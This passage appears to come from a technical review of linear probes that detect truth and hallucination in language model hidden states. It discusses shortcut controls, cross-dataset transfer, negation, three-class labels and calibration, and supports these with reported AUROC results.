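Training on shuffled labels is a common check for whether information about the test labels is leaking into training. Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.500 ± 0.003 with shuffled labels, so there was no such leak. The check can't detect shortcuts such as length, because shuffling breaks the link between label and length as well as the one between label and truth.

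Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The signal therefore comes from the model's training. But models also learn about style and plausibility in training, so this control doesn't show that the probes detect truth rather than one of those.

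A length-only baseline tests one possible shortcut. In the paired examples of Lee and colleagues, word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, while their probes reached about 0.95. Correcting for length changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the probes' performance, but tone, hedging and sentence structure could still contribute. A classifier trained only on the answers' wording would test many of these at once.

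Azaria and Mitchell tested on held-out topics, which rules out memorized facts but not every shortcut. They built most of their topics the same way, so a shortcut that comes from the construction method will also work on a new topic.

### PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is a larger attempt to separate real detection from benchmark artifacts. It tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models.

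Their text-only control uses no language model. It represents each answer by its word counts, weighting rare words more heavily, and measures how similar the wrong answer is to the reference answer. If this control does about as well as a probe, they attribute the probe's success to surface text. The table compares the control with SAPLMA, here a logistic regression on one layer, and with their own probe, DRIFT, a logistic regression on the differences between four upper layers.

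| Dataset | Text only | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth | n/a | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The most direct evidence of an artifact comes from HaluEval, where DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the supplied answers with freely generated ones. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also gives DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.91 in one table and 0.64 in another.

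The text-only control is also limited because it needs both the wrong answer and the reference to compare them. A probe could make the same comparison on the prompts Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe, which contain both answers. Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan show the model one answer at a time, so a text-only score of 0.98 doesn't establish that their HaluEval results come from the same artifact, although it is a good reason to check.

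HaluBench and RAGTruth are meant to be the clean tests, since their answers were free responses to a prompt. The paper's discussion gives a text-only score of about 0.50 on such data, but its results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench, so surface text seems to help there too. DRIFT and SAPLMA still score higher, both averaging 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39 on RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to its source documents, although their text says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57. The 0.78 came from a probe on the variance of hidden states across ten sampled answers, a supervised relative of EigenScore. If that score is correct, unfaithful answers in RAGTruth are much easier to detect than the paper suggests, and the variance across samples carries information that a single hidden state lacks.

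They also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The 30 AUROCs average 0.504, which is about chance. The best was 0.725, when DRIFT was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, and the worst was 0.307, when it was trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench. A score that low is more harmful than chance because a user would trust the wrong answers more than the right ones.

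### Four-class labels

Bhandari and colleagues designed labels that a probe cannot predict from the answer alone. They sample answers from the model and grade each one as correct or wrong. They make two copies of every answer and add the word "True" to one and "False" to the other. The probe reads the hidden state at the added word and predicts whether that word matches the answer's grade.

| Answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
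|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | Yes |
| Correct | "False" | No |
| Wrong | "True" | No |
| Wrong | "False" | Yes |

Only the answer and the added word ("True" or "False") together predict the label. Every answer appears once with the label "yes" and once with "no", so a score that depends only on the question and answer is the same both times. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, by the same cancellation that makes sampling measures fail on paired examples. The word alone doesn't predict the label either, because the training data contain equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so "True" and "False" each fit half the time.

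That combination can still give a probe a shortcut. In the length example, a probe that accepted "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones would be right 70% of the time in all four classes without any information about truth. A neural network can compute this combination itself, as in the earlier XOR example, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their main probe, a small network, may do so.

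Testing the probe on other datasets gives better evidence. Bhandari and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on questions from HaluEval and PopQA. For HaluEval, they had each model write its own answers instead of using the ones supplied with the dataset. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on correct-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer.

| AUROC | Gemma-2-2B: four-class | Binary | Llama-3.2-3B: four-class | Binary | Qwen2.5-3B: four-class | Binary |
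|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 | 0.687 | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.678 | 0.642 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The four-class probes do better in five of the six transfer tests. For Gemma and Llama, the binary probes do better on TriviaQA and worse on the other datasets, as one would expect if they rely on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, because its binary probe is much worse than its four-class probe even on TriviaQA. Its poor result on HaluEval may just reflect a weak probe. Gemma alone accounts for about two thirds of the four-class probes' average advantage, and for Llama their lead on HaluEval is only 0.016.

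Bhandari and colleagues also note that the two probes read different tokens. Adding "True" may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, much as the question in P(True) does, and this could help even with ordinary labels. Training a binary probe at the added word would separate this effect from that of the labels. The test sets also differ. For Llama on PopQA, the four-class result comes from 710 answers and the binary result from 2,883.

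The four-class probes also depend on the added word. When Bhandari and colleagues applied them to the end of the answer instead, the probe for Gemma still had an AUROC of 0.703 on TriviaQA, but the probes for Llama and Qwen were indistinguishable from chance.

Tests on the training dataset alone can also underestimate how much performance a simplified probe loses. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304-entry hidden states to their 64 leading directions and retrained the network. It kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA, the training dataset, and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA but was not reliably above chance on PopQA.

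### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that probes such as SAPLMA and CCS don't detect truth, partly because they fail on simple changes such as adding "not". Bao and colleagues replied that the language model causes this failure, not the probe. A weak model may have no single direction that represents truth for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain", so no probe can find one.

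In one study, researchers used eight Llama models to train four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements.

| Model (base and chat versions) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 in both |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (chat) |

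From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe. But the threshold for success is so low that an AUROC of 0.51, which would be useless in practice, counts as transfer.

The Llama-2-7B probe failed on all six topics, whereas a probe that had learned nothing relevant should score above 0.5 on some of them by luck. This suggests that its ranking is reversed, as would happen if it detected whether a city and country belong together. That match makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. Levinstein and Herrmann's warning therefore holds for smaller models, and a good score on affirmative statements can't show whether a given model is affected. Marks and Tegmark found that including negated statements in training makes such a cue less useful to the probe.

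### Different datasets, different directions

Lee and colleagues compared the mean differences from TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial. The average absolute cosine between two datasets was 0.12, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are related, but only weakly.

Within one dataset, the class means are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along their own mean difference. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.12 to it, the gap is only 12% as large. If the spread is the same, that is 0.18 standard deviations, for an AUROC of

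$$\Phi(0.18/\sqrt{2})\approx0.55$$

Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different geometry. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine of 0.85 between the halves' mean differences. They argue that dataset artifacts can't explain most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.12. But both halves have the same style of true and false answers, so a shared artifact would also produce a high cosine. A better test would compare two datasets built by different people around the same type of error.

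Moving a probe from supplied answers to a model's own answers is just as damaging. In the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pilot mentioned earlier, the paired-example mean difference scored 0.477 on generated answers. Lee and colleagues contrast this with 0.943 on paired examples, but the two scores seem to come from different probes. The 0.943 matches their best logistic regression, while the mean difference scored 0.815 on TruthfulQA with the base version of the model. The mean difference therefore probably fell from about 0.8 to 0.48, which still eliminates the whole signal. Generated answers may have a linear signal that this direction misses.

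Servedio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SAPLMA. Probes trained on the True-False statements did not generalize well to the models' own TriviaQA answers. Choosing a better cut-off brought no solid improvement, so the cut-off was not the main problem.

The best layer may also change with the dataset. For OPT-6.7B, their reproduction of SAPLMA was most accurate at layer 20 on the curated statements, and the last layer was among the worst. On 245 sentences generated by OPT, AUROC was highest at the last layer (0.772), compared with 0.718 at layer 20 and 0.676 at layer 16. The sample is small, but this difference is a reason to repeat the layer sweep on the target data.

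### Training on many datasets and other remedies

A shortcut that works in one dataset may be useless or misleading in another, so training on several datasets should favour what they share. Bhandari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues and work by Cho and colleagues as evidence that joint training improves transfer.

The cosines of Lee and colleagues give a rough idea of how far this could go. Suppose every dataset's mean difference has length 1 and a cosine of $c=0.12$ with every other. The average of $K$ such directions has a cosine with the direction of a new dataset of

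$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\bigl(1+(K-1)c\bigr)/K}}$$

This is 0.12 for one dataset, 0.19 for three and 0.26 for ten. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.12}$, or 0.35, however many datasets are added. With the same assumptions as before, an AUROC of 0.55 from one dataset would rise to 0.61 with ten and to at most 0.65 with any number. Joint training can do better by choosing weights that cancel dataset-specific noise. But if the shared component is this small, adding datasets alone won't make transfer reliable.

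Using labels from the target dataset is more dependable, though a few hundred may not be enough. Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B to a new dataset with 500 target examples. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the full target data, so they achieved less than half of the full-data probes' improvement over chance. Comparing the adapted probes with one trained only on the 500 target examples would show whether the source data helped.

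More relevant labels don't always produce a better probe, however. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU exam questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU. This may be because the model learned most of the simple facts, so their labels correspond well to what it represents, while many labels on hard exam questions concern facts it never learned. The result used supplied answers and seems to conflict with SAPLMA's failures, so training on simple facts is worth trying as a baseline but may not work in general.

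### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

Even a probe without shortcuts has to score statements that the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about invented cities, medicines and words in 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained several probes to separate true statements from false ones, then added conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they put the statement in a third class for statements that the model has no information about.

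This still failed often, with the probes confidently classifying many invented statements as true or false. A linear probe measures position along one direction, and its training does not ensure that unfamiliar statements fall in the middle. A probability of 0.95 can therefore mean either that the model represents a statement as true or that the statement is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

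Their own method, sAwMIL, trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on the hidden states of all tokens, and combines the three scores into probabilities. It classified statements better than the two-class probes and transferred better between the three datasets. A simpler three-class probe on the last token was also much better than the two-class probes, so including the third class in training accounts for much of the gain.

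A probe could also identify the third class by detecting unusual spellings, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", rather than missing knowledge. Real but obscure facts would be a harder test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented statements need further validation.

They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis. But adding a third class can produce this result even when true and false statements are exact opposites along one axis. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). The direction from the average of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the direction to "false", computed the same way, is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.8, whereas opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

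### Calibration on new data

Most of these transfer results measure ranking or accuracy, and calibration can fail even more badly. Suppose a probe gives half the answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and these probabilities are exactly right on the training dataset. Its AUROC is 0.90, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09. On a new dataset, the probe again gives each score to half the answers, but now half the answers in each group are correct, so the scores are unrelated to correctness. The AUROC falls to 0.50, the ECE rises to 0.40 and the Brier score rises to 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Recalibration could bring the ECE back to zero, but only by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

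Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, then measured their calibration and ranking on question answering and on tasks where the evidence is in the prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved ranking, but on TriviaQA and MMLU it improved calibration in only one case. On some of the tasks with evidence in the prompt, ranking improved but calibration got worse, which they attribute to overconfidence.

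A linear support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, was the best calibrated of their four probes. It was also the only one they corrected with Platt scaling. They fitted the correction on the training statements, so some of its benefit seems to carry over to the new questions.

They then used this probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers, 55% of which were correct. The probe gave 80% of the answers a probability above 0.5, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the cut-off is sensible. The filter rejects only 7% of the correct answers, but it also accepts nearly two thirds of the wrong ones.

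Other probes have been poorly calibrated on new data, including SAPLMA on OPT's generated sentences and the forecasting probe on questions from Al Jazeera. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only when new examples resemble the ones used to set it up, so it doesn't solve this problem.

A change in the share of correct answers is the easiest case, because adjusting the constant $b$ can correct it. If the ranking has also deteriorated, the researcher needs new labels to measure how much information the score still contains. Checking calibration takes more labels than checking ranking. With 200 labelled answers, a perfectly calibrated probe can easily show an ECE of 0.07, so that many would reveal a collapse like the one in the example above but not a moderate loss of calibration.
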